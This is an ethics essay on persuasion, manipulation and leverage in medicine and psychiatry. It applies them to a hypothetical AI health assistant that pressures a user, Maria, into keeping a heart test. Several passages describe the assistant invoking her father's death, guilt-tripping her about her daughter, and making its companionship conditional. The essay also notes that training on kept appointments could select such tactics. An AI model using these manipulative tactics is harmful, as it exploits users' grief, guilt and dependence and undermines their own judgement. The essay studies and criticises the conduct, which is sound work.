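A doctor who convinces a patient changes what the patient wants. A woman with bowel cancer had to choose between two equally effective drugs, which Fleisje calls Fliri and Flox. She preferred Fliri because another doctor had told her Flox could cause incapacitating numbness. Her doctor explained how to avoid severe numbness, and why the diarrhoea that Fliri can cause was particularly dangerous for her. The woman then said Flox felt like the best choice.

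In Fleisje's sense of persuasion, the patient agrees to a treatment but still doesn't want it. A man who needed a kidney-stone operation asked for a general anaesthetic because he dreaded being awake and having a needle in his spine. The doctor preferred a spinal block, which numbs the lower body. She asked about his fears, offered him sedatives and pain relief, and told him he had probably had a spinal block before without remembering it. When he still wanted the general anaesthetic, she examined him and said the spinal block was worth trying. He asked again, and she replied that a general anaesthetic would stop his breathing, "which is actually scary in itself". He hesitantly agreed to the spinal block.

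Fleisje uses "persuading" in an unusual sense. Elsewhere in this discussion the word means offering reasons, which is closer to what she calls convincing. Persuading in her sense may include reasons too, but what matters is that the doctor refuses to let the patient's preference settle the question.

Fleisje considers this paternalistic and objects that the doctor dismisses the patient's wishes during the conversation, and that the patient may then undergo a treatment he doesn't want. She thinks the unwanted treatment is often worse. Many philosophers say that the paternalist insults people by claiming to know better, but doctors usually know more about medicine, and an unwanted needle in the spine seems worse than feeling insulted.

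The films can't show what the patients really thought, and Fleisje acknowledges that she is partly assuming the man hadn't changed his mind. The cancer patient told her doctor, "You are the one, of course, with the competence and experience", so she may have been deferring more than agreeing. Fleisje therefore judges doctors by what they are trying to do. A doctor who means only to recommend, but whose patient gives in out of respect, has generally done nothing wrong.

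An assistant's developer would find the distinction hard to measure. If Maria keeps her appointment, the company's records will look the same whether she came to want the test or just wanted the messages to stop. Any system that learns from kept appointments would learn to wear people down whenever that worked. The company could ask users afterwards whether they had changed their minds, but some would say yes to end the conversation.

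Fleisje declines to give doctors a checklist for when persuasion is acceptable, because trying to remember it might distract them from the patient. That reason applies less to software developers, who can write and test their rules in advance. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, a 2022 article by Oxman and colleagues, could be a starting point for those rules. They consider persuasion easier to justify when the advice is more certain, the risk is greater and the decision affects other people more.

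### "She will thank you later"

People who press others often expect gratitude, and sometimes they get it. Siouta, Olsson and Waldréus interviewed ten Swedish nurses for *Nurses' perceptions of patient involvement in shared decision-making in cardiovascular care* (2023). One nurse said that acutely ill patients often feel safe with a paternalistic nurse and like it when someone takes charge, but the researchers did not ask any patients whether they agreed.

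*The four principles of bioethics in cases of Anosognosia* describes a psychiatric case that better supports the argument. A 33-year-old man had stopped taking his medication and believed that God was speaking to him. After a long conversation and much persuasion, he agreed to take a drug that had helped him before. Within two weeks his delusions had gone, and he was grateful. His gratitude supports the argument because his judgement had been impaired when he was reluctant, and the treatment restored it. Even while ill, he had been willing to try something that would help him "think more clearly". Maria isn't deluded, so there is no reason to trust her later judgement over her present one just because it comes later.

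Dworkin's 1972 essay describes parents as wagering that their child will eventually see the point of a restriction. That makes sense for children, who are still developing the ability to judge such things, but a 52-year-old woman already has that ability, even if she uses it badly this time.

A person can also be grateful for a result and angry about how it came about. Dax Cowart was terribly burned in 1973, and doctors treated him for months despite his repeated demands that they stop. He later became a lawyer and said he was happy to be alive, but he still insisted that the doctors had been wrong to override him. Maria, too, could be glad she had the test and still hate the way the assistant used her father to get her to have it.

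Thanks are also biased evidence. Users who feel manipulated may stop using the product, so the company will hear mostly from those who stayed. Sharma and colleagues found that users can give high ratings to conversations that risk distorting their judgement. The pressure might even cause Maria's gratitude, if she comes to believe that she would have died without the assistant's help. Her permission beforehand would be much better evidence. If she had once said, "Don't let me talk myself out of this test", the assistant could remind her of it, though she would still be free to change her mind.

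### Doctor, friend or neither?

The same words can be acceptable from one person and outrageous from another. If Maria's brother said, "You know how Dad ended", she might be upset, but he lost his father too. If a receptionist at the clinic said it, Maria would probably complain.

Doctors are entitled to press patients partly because they have examined them, answer to a regulator and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Swindell and colleagues rely on that duty when they ask patients to trust doctors with persuasive techniques. An assistant may know as much medicine as Maria's doctor, but it has not examined her and has no licence to lose. The company behind it also has a commercial interest in keeping her as a user, which may not always match her interest in good advice.

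Friends don't need special permission to press each other. Mill thought that other people's stake in how someone's life goes is usually trifling compared with that person's own, but he made an exception for strong personal attachment. A friend who begs Maria to have the test will grieve if she dies. The friend has probably confided in her too, and risks losing the friendship by going too far. An assistant may know more of Maria's secrets than any friend does, but there is no good evidence that it has anything comparable at stake.

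The assistant also resembles a government in that a company sets its policy for millions of people at once. In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner (2024) argues that state paternalism has an advantage over paternalism between individuals because the state is distant from its citizens. A seat-belt law, for instance, doesn't single out a driver because of her private troubles. An assistant that uses Maria's history loses that advantage, since it applies a company's general policy through the most personal facts it has about her.

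The assistant may still tell Maria that her father's heart disease raises her own risk. It needs no special relationship with her to do that, just as a stranger needs none to shout that a bridge is broken. But it does need one to say that it has liked being there for her all these months and can't go on like this. In that conditional message, the assistant presents itself as a hurt friend, and the message's force depends on Maria believing that it is one.

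## When does an appeal to someone's past become manipulation?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and won't use force, so the entry lists ten other tactics he could try. He could focus her attention on something she fears about her plan and heighten the fear. He could make her feel guilty for preferring it, or threaten to withdraw his friendship. These three tactics closely resemble the father's-death message, the daughter message and the conditional message.

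People would ordinarily call all ten tactics manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common and why they are wrong. In Maria's case, the question of why they are wrong matters just as much as what they have in common, because the assistant is steering her towards something good for her.

### What makes an influence manipulative?

On one view, manipulation bypasses reason. The usual illustration is an advert that flashes past too quickly to see and makes people want a drink. Such adverts probably don't work, but if they did, they would change what people do without giving them anything to think about. But Irving's tactics all leave Tonya thinking about what to do, so none of them would count as manipulation on this view. Widening the view to include every influence that isn't a reason would make dressing well for a job interview count as manipulation, since one good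 suit is poor evidence of how a person usually behaves.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They accept that this can cost people money, but think the deeper harm is to their autonomy. People can hardly resist or question an influence they don't know about. Nagging is the hardest case for this account, because a teenager who keeps asking for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Guilt trips are usually just as obvious. Klenk concludes in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt.

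In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of certain standards for belief, attention and emotion, as the manipulator understands them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulation is therefore wrong in much the same way as lying, except that a person can be tricked into a feeling as well as a belief.

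This account has trouble with emotional blackmail. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, imagines a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is appropriate. In a 2025 book, Noggle answers that acting against one's own better judgement is also a mistake, and that pressure works by getting people to do this. But the wife may reasonably judge that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband. Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Their definition covers the husband but not Iago, who manipulates Othello by planting a handkerchief, without pressuring him.

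Klenk thinks the fault lies in how the manipulator chooses a method. Manipulators pick whatever works, rather than choosing a method because it will help someone see their reasons, as people who persuade do. His test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed any reasons. In earlier work, Klenk called the manipulator's attitude carelessness. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care.

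On Klenk's account, a politician who doesn't care about the environment manipulates voters if he gives them good arguments for protecting it purely because the arguments win votes. Klenk accepts this odd consequence. But the voters heard good arguments and could check them, so it seems at least as natural to call the politician a hypocrite but not a manipulator.

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a single definition could cover every case and offers two accounts of his own. He also thinks we can decide whether an act is manipulative before deciding whether it is wrong. In a 2015 essay, he had called an influence manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. It is hard to say how much engagement is sufficient. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets do little to make smokers deliberate, but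 it is far from obvious that they are manipulative, even when they show smokers nothing they didn't know.

### Can a frightening memory help someone think?

Those pictures and the family-history message, which is painful as well as informative, are a problem for anyone who treats emotion as the opposite of reason. Philosophers often say instead that emotions can fit or fail to fit their objects. Fear fits a real danger, guilt fits a wrong one has done, and grief fits a loss. A pedestrian who feels nothing as a car runs a red light towards her is no more rational than one who is frightened. Klenk's account allows for this, since he thinks many of the ways people respond to reasons are emotional.

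Memory can help in the same way. Maria might know the statistics on heart disease but treat it as something that happens to other people. If thinking about her father makes her take the danger seriously for the first time, the memory has improved her judgement without giving her new information.

The opposing view is that a vivid memory distorts the weight people give to evidence. Maria's father's death is a single case, and it can take up far more of her attention than it deserves as evidence about her own heart. By Noggle's standard for attention, that is a fault even if the message is entirely true. The pregnant doctor in *Beneficent Persuasion*, swayed by the sight of one baby, is an example of the distortion this view warns against.

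Either view can be right, depending on why Maria wants to cancel. Suppose that 5 in 100 people in her position have heart disease that needs treatment. If she has been acting as though the figure were zero, a reminder of her father's death may bring her closer to the truth. But if she is cancelling because she is certain the test will find what killed him, she is acting as though the figure were nearly 100, and the same reminder pushes her further from it. The assistant can't tell which effect the reminder will have unless it asks her why she wants to cancel.

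Even when the memory of her father's death pushes Maria in the right direction, it can push her too far. The message about his death would be just as frightening if the real risk were 1 in 10,000, because the story of how he died stays the same whatever the evidence, while a statement about risk can be made stronger or weaker to match it. Her grief is a fitting response to his death, but how much she misses him is no guide to how likely she is to be ill, so a message that uses her grief to sway her decision about a heart test misuses it.

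The defenders of vividness have shown that a painful memory may sometimes help someone think, but not that it is safe to use one without knowing how much the person already fears the risk. An assistant could reduce the danger by stating the actual risk alongside the memory, so that Maria could use it to correct her fear.

### Which of the messages are manipulative?

The table shows the result of applying each account to the first four messages. The conditional message and the timed message come later, because one depends on leverage and the other on a hidden choice of date.

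| Account of manipulation | Plain advice | Family history | Father's death | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No, since she can still think it over | No, for the same reason |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | Possibly | Yes, because refusing costs her guilt |
| Hidden exploitation of weaknesses (Susser and colleagues) | No | No | Only if she can't see why the assistant chose the story | Probably not, since the guilt trip is obvious |
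| Faulty beliefs, attention or emotions (Noggle) | No | No | Yes, if the aim is more fear than the risk warrants | Yes, if the aim is more guilt than she deserves |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Depends on why the assistant chose it | Depends on why the assistant chose it | Very likely | Very likely |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | No | No | Probably | Probably |

None of the accounts gives a reason to object to the wording of the first two messages. The plain advice is slanted, since it mentions a preventable heart attack but not the weeks of dread. However, Maria already knows about the dread and can argue back.

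The accounts disagree most about the daughter message. If manipulation must be hidden, this message probably isn't manipulation, because Maria can see that the assistant is trying to make her feel guilty. That is a good reason to doubt that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues were writing about online manipulation, where the influence is often invisible, and their account fits the timed message much better than the daughter message.

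Noggle and Klenk disagree about whether manipulation requires an intent to lead someone astray, and this matters more for an AI than for a person. Suppose a company trains its assistant to get people to keep appointments, and the assistant drifts towards stories about dead parents because they increase attendance. Nobody at the company meant to frighten anyone more than the facts justify, and it is unclear whether the assistant can intend anything. On Noggle's 1996 account, it is hard to identify anyone who tried to lead Maria astray. On Klenk's account, the assistant's messages are clearly manipulative, because the training process selected them for their effect and would have done so whether or not they revealed a reason. Even the plain advice would count as manipulative if the assistant had chosen it in that way.

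The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several ways to handle influence by machines. One is to say they manipulate only in a looser sense of the word. Another is to blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. The second seems more useful here, because the company can change the training and Maria can't. But Klenk's account also has a drawback for her, because she can judge a message by reading it but can't find out how a model came to write it.

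### What would change the verdict?

The philosopher Anne Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than finding the feature that makes people call something manipulative and asking whether that feature is a problem. The messages about Maria's father and daughter have several such features, and we can see how much each contributes by changing them one at a time.

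Both messages contain inaccuracies. One says Maria is "doing what he did", but her father ignored chest pain, while she is cancelling a follow-up test and hasn't mentioned any pain. The other calls her daughter "terrified", when Maria told the assistant that her daughter was afraid of losing her. It also accuses Maria of "choosing to put her through that", although the daughter was afraid before cancelling came up and may not know about the appointment. Both messages would be much less persuasive without these inaccuracies.

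An accurate message can still be irrelevant. If Maria's father had died at 55 in a car crash, after telling himself that a dashboard warning light was nothing, the assistant could write almost the same message. It might upset her almost as much, but it would have no bearing on her heart. A developer could run a practical version of Klenk's test by changing the stored cause of death to a car crash. If the model still brings up the father, the medical evidence was not why it chose the story.

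The daughter's fear is relevant to what is at stake, but it doesn't make guilt fitting, because guilt would be fitting only if Maria were wronging her daughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows that inducing guilt may not be manipulative when someone is planning something seriously immoral, but skipping one's own heart test is far from seriously immoral.

How much fear is proportionate depends on the danger. If Maria were having chest pain and dismissing it as indigestion, as her father did, it would be hard to object to an assistant that told her to call an ambulance and then bluntly pointed out the parallel. A follow-up test that she can rebook next week doesn't warrant the same alarm. Maria might also reasonably want to hear once that her father's illness raises her own risk, but an assistant that tells her five times is nagging.

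Whether a message is manipulative can depend on its purpose, even when the words are the same. If Maria asks why the test matters more for her than for a friend of the same age, her father's illness is the answer. If she has heard the plain advice and declined it, and the assistant then brings up her father to see whether that will move her, it is treating him as a tool. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A kind purpose doesn't remove this problem, because someone acting out of kindness can still look for the most effective lever.

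If the assistant is open about why it raises her past, Maria can object. It could tell her that it is mentioning her father because his illness affects her risk, and that it will drop the subject if she prefers. That would answer the worry about hidden influence, but it wouldn't make an undeserved guilt trip fair, just as a relative who says "I'm going to make you feel terrible about this" and then does so can be open and still unfair.

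With these changes, even a message that mentions the death can be acceptable. The assistant might write: "Your father ignored chest pain and died at 55. You haven't mentioned any pain, so your situation is different, but his history does raise your risk. This test can show whether you need treatment." Maria may find that painful, but every part helps her understand her position, and the assistant could justify each sentence if she asked.

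### Is manipulation for someone's own good still wrong?

The test is assumed to be good for Maria, so any objection to the message about her father's death is to its method, not its result. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, gave AI developers terms for this distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which counts both manipulation and reasoned argument as persuasion. Outcome harm comes from what people end up believing or doing, and process harm comes from how a system influenced them. If an AI gives someone sound reasons to eat better and the person develops an eating disorder, the harm is only in the outcome. An AI that manipulates someone into a decision still causes process harm when the decision turns out well.

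At the time, AI companies mostly tried to prevent bad outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues wanted them to look at the process of persuasion as well, partly because outcomes vary too much between people. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

The researchers didn't object to a system using what it knows about someone. They thought that personalisation does little process harm in itself, and that giving a person with a history of burnout reasons to take a break is part of arguing well. But they warned that personalisation can make manipulation more effective, such as when a system frightens someone who is prone to anxiety. The family-history message is like the burnout example, and the message about the father's death is like the anxiety example. The researchers also admitted that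 the two uses are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

They also argued that there is widespread consensus against the process harms of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen has since challenged that consensus in a 2026 article, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He argues that no feature that makes an act wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He adds that manipulation is often a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get past their fears when reasoning with them would fail or backfire. Someone who uses a little charm to put a nervous guest at ease is manipulating them, in Cohen's broad sense, but has done nothing bad. De Marco and Davies's *Manipulation* introduces a debate between Cohen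 and Noggle in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with replies from four other philosophers due in March 2027.

Massimo Renzo defends nearly the opposite position. He thinks manipulators exploit a person's ability to act for reasons and turn it to their own ends. Even a manipulator who aims at the other person's happiness is imposing an end, he argues, because that person should be free to choose whether and how to pursue their own goals. If he is right, sending Maria the message about her father's death wrongs her even if it saves her life and she had always wanted to live to 90.

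A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry helps compare the two positions. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. It is hard to condemn him, but he plausibly should have helped her without manipulation if he could, which suggests that his method was wrong in some way even though the result justified it. On this view, manipulation always counts against an act, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Hardly any philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes, since few would object to manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

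Others hold that manipulation is wrong only by default. In Marcia Baron's version, the presumption against it can disappear altogether in some settings and be outweighed in others. A playwright who works on an audience's emotions and a footballer who feints owe nobody an apology. In Irving's case, the same act might be right on either view, but what he owes Tonya afterwards would differ. He may owe her an explanation if he wronged her for a good reason, but he owes her nothing if the presumption never applied.

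Maria asked for help with her appointments, whereas people at the theatre or on the football pitch have chosen to be where they know others will play on their feelings or try to fool them. Cohen's examples also give little support to the message about her father's death, because they mostly involve easing someone's fear or embarrassment, and this message makes her fear worse. Someone could accept that much everyday manipulation is harmless and still think this case needs a justification.

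Sunstein thinks someone might be justified in manipulating a spouse, or a doctor in manipulating a patient, to reduce a serious risk to the other person's health. That may be true when nothing gentler would work. But the assistant can use the family-history message, which contains the same medical evidence, and it can ask Maria why she wants to cancel. Until it has tried both, the benefit of getting her to the test doesn't count in favour of frightening her, because she might well go without being frightened. If she still refuses, the argument for manipulation becomes stronger, but it then depends on how likely and how serious the danger is, which is much less clear in a routine follow-up than in Tonya's case.

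Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that an AI system with a benign aim, such as healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means, and that the ethical problem remains if it bypasses the user's reasoning or consent. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented conversations, with another model playing the user and a third scoring 15 manipulative tactics. One of the tested models, DeepSeek-V3.2, shifted its tactics when given benign instructions as well as harmful ones. The test involved no real people, so it can't show how much these tactics would affect anyone. But it suggests that a developer who tells an assistant to look after its users should check which tactics the assistant then adopts.

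Klenk also worries that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems will become worse at judging for themselves. A single frightening message probably wouldn't do that to Maria. But if her assistant got her to every appointment by reminding her how her father died, she might never learn to tell an important test from an optional one. She would then be badly prepared when its advice was wrong.

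## What has psychiatry learned from using leverage on patients?

In the conditional message, the assistant tells Maria that it can't go on as before unless she keeps her appointment. Psychiatric staff can be tempted to set similar conditions. Some of their patients refuse treatment that has kept them well, and many depend on staff for other help, such as with housing, benefits and contact with their children. The law regulates the use of force by staff, such as detaining someone in hospital, but it mostly leaves them to decide what to say to get a patient to agree. An assistant can't detain anyone, so the useful comparison is with the pressure staff apply by talking.

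### From persuasion to compulsion

In 2008 the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked these pressures in what has become the field's most influential hierarchy. *Persuasion or coercion?* (Valenti and Giacco, 2022) illustrates the hierarchy's first four levels with an invented patient, a 30-year-old woman with bipolar disorder who stays well on medication and quickly becomes ill without it. The last row of the table adds compulsion.

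| Pressure | What the clinician does | With this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives reasons | Explains the evidence for the medication and her own pattern of relapses |
| Interpersonal leverage | Uses the patient's emotional dependence on a clinician, relative or carer | Reminds her that he has always been there to help and wouldn't advise anything against her interests |
| Inducement | Offers something extra for agreeing | Offers her a lift to a sale of children's clothes, but only if she is reasonably well |
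| Threat | Says that refusing will cost her something | Warns that she may lose her next visit with her daughters, and that he must inform social services |
| Compulsion | Treats her without her agreement | Has her detained in hospital |

Szmukler and Appelbaum argued that clinicians need a stronger justification for each step up in pressure. They counted only certain threats as coercion, and they used a test from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer to distinguish threats from inducements. The test compares what will happen to a patient who refuses with how the clinician ought to treat that patient anyway, which Wertheimer called the moral baseline. If refusing would leave the patient worse off than this baseline, the clinician is making a threat. Otherwise, the clinician is offering an inducement.

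*When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* (Hempeler et al., 2024) gives the example of a clinician who tells a patient to take her medication or stay in hospital. If she came in voluntarily and has a right to leave, this is a threat. If a court has committed her for six weeks and allows her out early only if she takes her medication, the same words are an offer, because if she refuses, she stays only as long as the court had already ordered.

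Wertheimer holds that a threat is coercive only if it leaves the person no reasonable alternative. A robber who demands "your money or your life" coerces his victim, but someone who threatens to take a cashier's sandwich unless she hands over the money in the till does not, although he is still behaving badly.

The test works only if people agree on what staff owe their patients. In another of Valenti and Giacco's cases, a team tells a man with schizophrenia that it will help him avoid eviction only if he takes medication or regularly attends a drop-in centre. This is a threat if the team ought to help him keep his home anyway; otherwise it is an offer.

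The warning in the plain advice, that Maria could have a preventable heart attack, is a prediction because the assistant wouldn't cause the heart attack. Some of the professionals in Valenti and Giacco's study defended the warning about the daughters in the same way, as a fact the patient needed to know. Their defence is weaker because the clinician has some influence over whether the visit goes ahead.

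### Is an appeal to a long relationship leverage?

*Leverage and other informal pressures in community psychiatric services in England* (Canvin, Rugkåsa and colleagues, 2013) uses interviews with 29 patients to develop a stricter definition of leverage, which requires a lever, a condition and direct communication. *The use of leverage in community mental health* (Dunn, Sinclair and colleagues) spells out these requirements. Someone must make an explicit proposal that ties a particular thing, such as housing, to the patient's choice, and the patient must believe that this person has the power to carry it out.

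A clinician who reminds his patient that he has always been there for her is using interpersonal leverage in Szmukler and Appelbaum's hierarchy. It isn't leverage as Canvin and colleagues define it, because he has set no condition. It would be if he said he would stop visiting unless she took her tablets.

His reminder is also partly evidence. If he has given her good advice for years, she has a reason to trust him now, just as Maria's father's illness gives her a reason to have the test. But when the assistant tells Maria that it has "liked being here" for her, it gives her no reason to think it is right about her heart.

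The conditional message also counts as leverage under the stricter definition. It makes the assistant's company depend on the appointment, and Maria has some reason to believe that the assistant can change how it talks to her. The messages about the father's death and the daughter set no condition, so they aren't leverage in this sense, though they may be wrong for other reasons.

### How common is leverage?

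In *Use of Leverage to Improve Adherence to Psychiatric Treatment in the Community* (2005), Monahan, Redlich and colleagues interviewed about 200 outpatients in each of five US cities. They asked the patients whether anyone had ever made housing, money or leniency from the courts depend on accepting treatment, and whether a court had ordered them to accept treatment outside hospital. Depending on the city, 44% to 59% had experienced at least one of these forms of leverage. Housing was the most common form, experienced by 23% to 40% of patients. Patients who were younger, more severely ill or often in hospital reported more leverage.

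In England, Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2016) report in *Coercion in mental health* that 35% of 417 patients had experienced leverage, compared with 51% of the Americans, but the rate was 63% among English patients in substance misuse services. Canvin and colleagues suggest that differences between the welfare systems may explain the gap. The comparison is rough, because the English survey included access to children and the American one included court-ordered treatment. Monahan and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as a national estimate, since they didn't choose the cities at random.

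These surveys asked about material and legal levers, which *Is the continuum of coercion in psychiatry really a continuum?* classes as inducements and threats. They didn't measure interpersonal leverage, the kind of pressure in the conditional message. It could easily be more common, because staff need no money or control over anyone's housing to use it. In *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* (Pelto-Piri, Kjellin and colleagues, 2019), some staff said they used it almost all the time with patients who had come to trust them, while others thought it wrong to use the relationship at all. One staff member had told suicidal patients, "I'd be really sad if you took your own life." Few people would object to that, but some staff worried that such appeals could turn into blackmail.

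### Does leverage work?

Nobody has shown that using leverage on psychiatric patients helps them. Hotzy and Jaeger (2016), in *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment*, reviewed 21 publications and found no experiment that tested the clinical effect of informal pressure. Many staff believed that it helped patients stick to treatment, but they were presumably more likely to remember the patients who came to accept treatment than those who dropped out.

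*Leverage, the Treatment Relationship, and Treatment Participation* (McNiel, Gormley and Binder, 2013) is the study most relevant to Maria. Of its 198 outpatients in San Francisco, 37% had experienced leverage in the previous six months. They were no more likely than the others to take their medication or keep their appointments. Patients who felt more coerced, whether or not anyone had used leverage on them, reported taking their medication more reliably but were less satisfied with their treatment. Feeling coerced had no clear link with keeping appointments, which is what the assistant wants Maria to do.

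A survey like this can't separate cause from effect. Staff may use leverage on the patients least likely to cooperate, in which case an equal result could mean that the leverage worked. But the researchers recruited participants in clinic waiting rooms, so they wouldn't have met anyone driven away by pressure.

The evidence is mixed on how leverage affects patients' opinions of their care. In the English survey, leverage made little difference to how coercive, fair or effective patients judged their care to be. Hotzy and Jaeger describe a Swiss survey in which patients who had experienced informal coercion considered their treatment less fair. *Measurement of perceived pressures in psychiatry* notes that researchers know much less about the harms of informal pressure than about those of formal coercion.

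Burns and colleagues ran a randomised trial of legal compulsion with 336 patients with psychosis who were leaving hospital. They assigned each patient either to a community treatment order, which typically meant about six months of compulsory supervision, or to a much shorter period of supervised leave. Within a year, 36% of each group had returned to hospital. The trial is a reason to doubt that pushing people harder reliably gets better results, though compulsory supervision is very different from a message on Maria's phone.

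### What do clinicians think of using the relationship?

Valenti and Giacco analysed 36 focus groups from 2014, in which 227 mental health professionals from nine countries discussed cases like those above. They considered two examples of interpersonal leverage. In one, a clinician has always supported the woman with bipolar disorder. In the other, a clinician who has repeatedly saved the man with schizophrenia from eviction tells him that it is frustrating to keep providing care unless he engages more with treatment.

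Some participants thought such appeals were part of caring for someone. A psychiatrist in Chile described interpersonal leverage as a "therapeutic bond" of mutual respect. Another in Mexico accepted handling a patient's emotions as long as the aim was the patient's wellbeing and not the clinician's benefit. Others saw such appeals as an abuse of trust. An Italian psychiatrist said that doctors who use a patient's trust to change the patient's mind are being coercive, and a Canadian nurse called the practice unprofessional.

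Part of the disagreement may come from using one name for two quite different appeals. The woman's clinician asks her to trust him because of what he has done for her. The man's clinician hints that the help may stop, which is much closer to what the assistant says to Maria.

Valenti and Giacco conclude that influence becomes coercive when a professional uses a lever, makes a conditional offer and leaves the patient without a free choice. They distinguish "if you do this, I will help" from "I will help if, and only if, you do this". Someone who refuses the first offer might still get help, but can't expect it after refusing the second. The conditional message is of the second kind, since the assistant promises to talk as usual if Maria goes and says it can't if she doesn't.

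They also think that every form of pressure needs justification, not only the stronger forms, and that staff often don't notice when they are using it. No patients took part in their study, so it can't show how patients would have judged these cases.

An AI company would find it hard to meet the Mexican psychiatrist's condition because it has a commercial interest in keeping users. Even if the assistant is trying only to get Maria to her test, by sending the message it also teaches her to value its companionship and fear losing it.

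### Four duties for staff who use leverage

Dunn and colleagues don't think leverage is always wrong. They ask staff to consider whether they would be meeting their duties to benefit the patient and other people, treat patients fairly and respect the patient's autonomy. Staff must be able to meet these duties whether the patient accepts the proposal or refuses it.

The duty to benefit the patient limits what staff may use as leverage. In one case, Jack, a 24-year-old with schizophrenia, lives with parents who struggle to cope with his aggression. His team offers to help him find his own home if he stops using cannabis. Dunn and colleagues argue that if Jack's wellbeing and his parents' safety require him to move, the team should help him without conditions. They also worry that leverage could make patients more dependent on a service and less able to take charge of their own recovery.

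Benefiting others includes protecting a patient's children and supporting relatives who provide care, but not helping an employer meet its targets or avoid bad publicity. Those may be welcome side effects, but they shouldn't be the reason for using leverage. Under this duty, an assistant may consider Maria's daughter, but threatening to withdraw from Maria would be a poor way to look after her daughter.

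Rewarding reluctant patients is hard to do fairly because it leaves out those who have cooperated all along. Pressure from an assistant would be unfair because some users would feel it more than others. The conditional message that a user with a busy social life could laugh at might make a lonely user dread losing the only regular conversation in their day.

Dunn and colleagues discuss Ann, a mother of three with severe depression, whose team tells her that social services will probably assess her children's welfare if she relapses. They argue that such a proposal may restrict a patient's liberty but not her autonomy, because she must still work out what she values and choose accordingly. This seems too favorable a view of leverage. A robber's victim also has to decide whether he values his wallet more than his life, but nobody would say that the robber had respected his autonomy.

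Their practical advice is more convincing. Staff should say exactly what will happen if a patient refuses, because patients may hear a condition that nobody intended. Ann could take her team's warning as a forecast or as a threat. Maria would face the same uncertainty if the assistant told her "I can't go on like this", which might mean that it will become colder, stop replying or do nothing.

### Can mild pressure be coercive?

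Hempeler and colleagues object that Szmukler and Appelbaum pay too much attention to what the clinician says and too little to who is saying it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Rhodes, in which a notorious mobster asks a grocer to sell him apples below the market price. The mobster neither threatens nor intends any harm, and the same request from an ordinary customer would be haggling, but the grocer agrees because he is afraid of what will happen if he refuses.

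In one psychiatric example, Mika can no longer live alone and is applying for a place in assisted housing. She is tired and wants to skip group therapy. Her psychiatrist, who is writing the report that will decide her application, says, "I would be very disappointed if you didn't attend today's session." He recently treated another patient whose application failed. Mika goes to therapy because she fears a bad report. If her peer support worker said the same thing, she would risk only his disappointment.

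Hempeler and colleagues therefore define coercion by what the patient has good reason to believe. One person coerces another when four conditions hold:

1. The first person proposes that the other do something.
2. The other person believes that refusing will leave them worse off than the moral baseline.
3. The circumstances justify that belief.
4. Given the belief, they understandably see no reasonable alternative.

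On this account, Mika's psychiatrist coerces her even if he never meant to write a bad report. Hempeler and colleagues argue that accidental coercion, which some people will find odd, fits the evidence. They cite two studies in which patients reported informal coercion and nurses said, in more than half of those cases, that they had only used persuasion. A clinician who didn't realise they were coercing a patient may have an excuse, but it gets weaker once someone has pointed out the problem.

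Because the account requires the belief to be justified, not every fear counts as proof of coercion. In *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment*, Khalid and Brendel (2024) agree with the account's general idea but ask who decides which fears are reasonable. A wealthy patient who has only known comfortable private clinics may hear "I would really like you to take your antipsychotic medication" as a suggestion. A poor patient who has taken such drugs during forced stays in public hospitals may reasonably hear an order. A hospital's reputation can have a similar effect, even if its staff are kind.

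Repetition can also make persuasion harder to resist. In *Perceived determinants of the use of coercion*, some staff in child and adolescent psychiatry described repeating their arguments over time to wear down a patient's resistance. Staff can do this only during their shifts, but an assistant could raise Maria's appointment every time she opened the app.

### What does an assistant hold over Maria?

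The assistant has none of the levers in the surveys, since it can't evict Maria, stop her benefits or take away her daughter. But she may be fond of it and rely on it for practical help. It also has months of notes about her, so moving to another assistant could mean explaining her life again.

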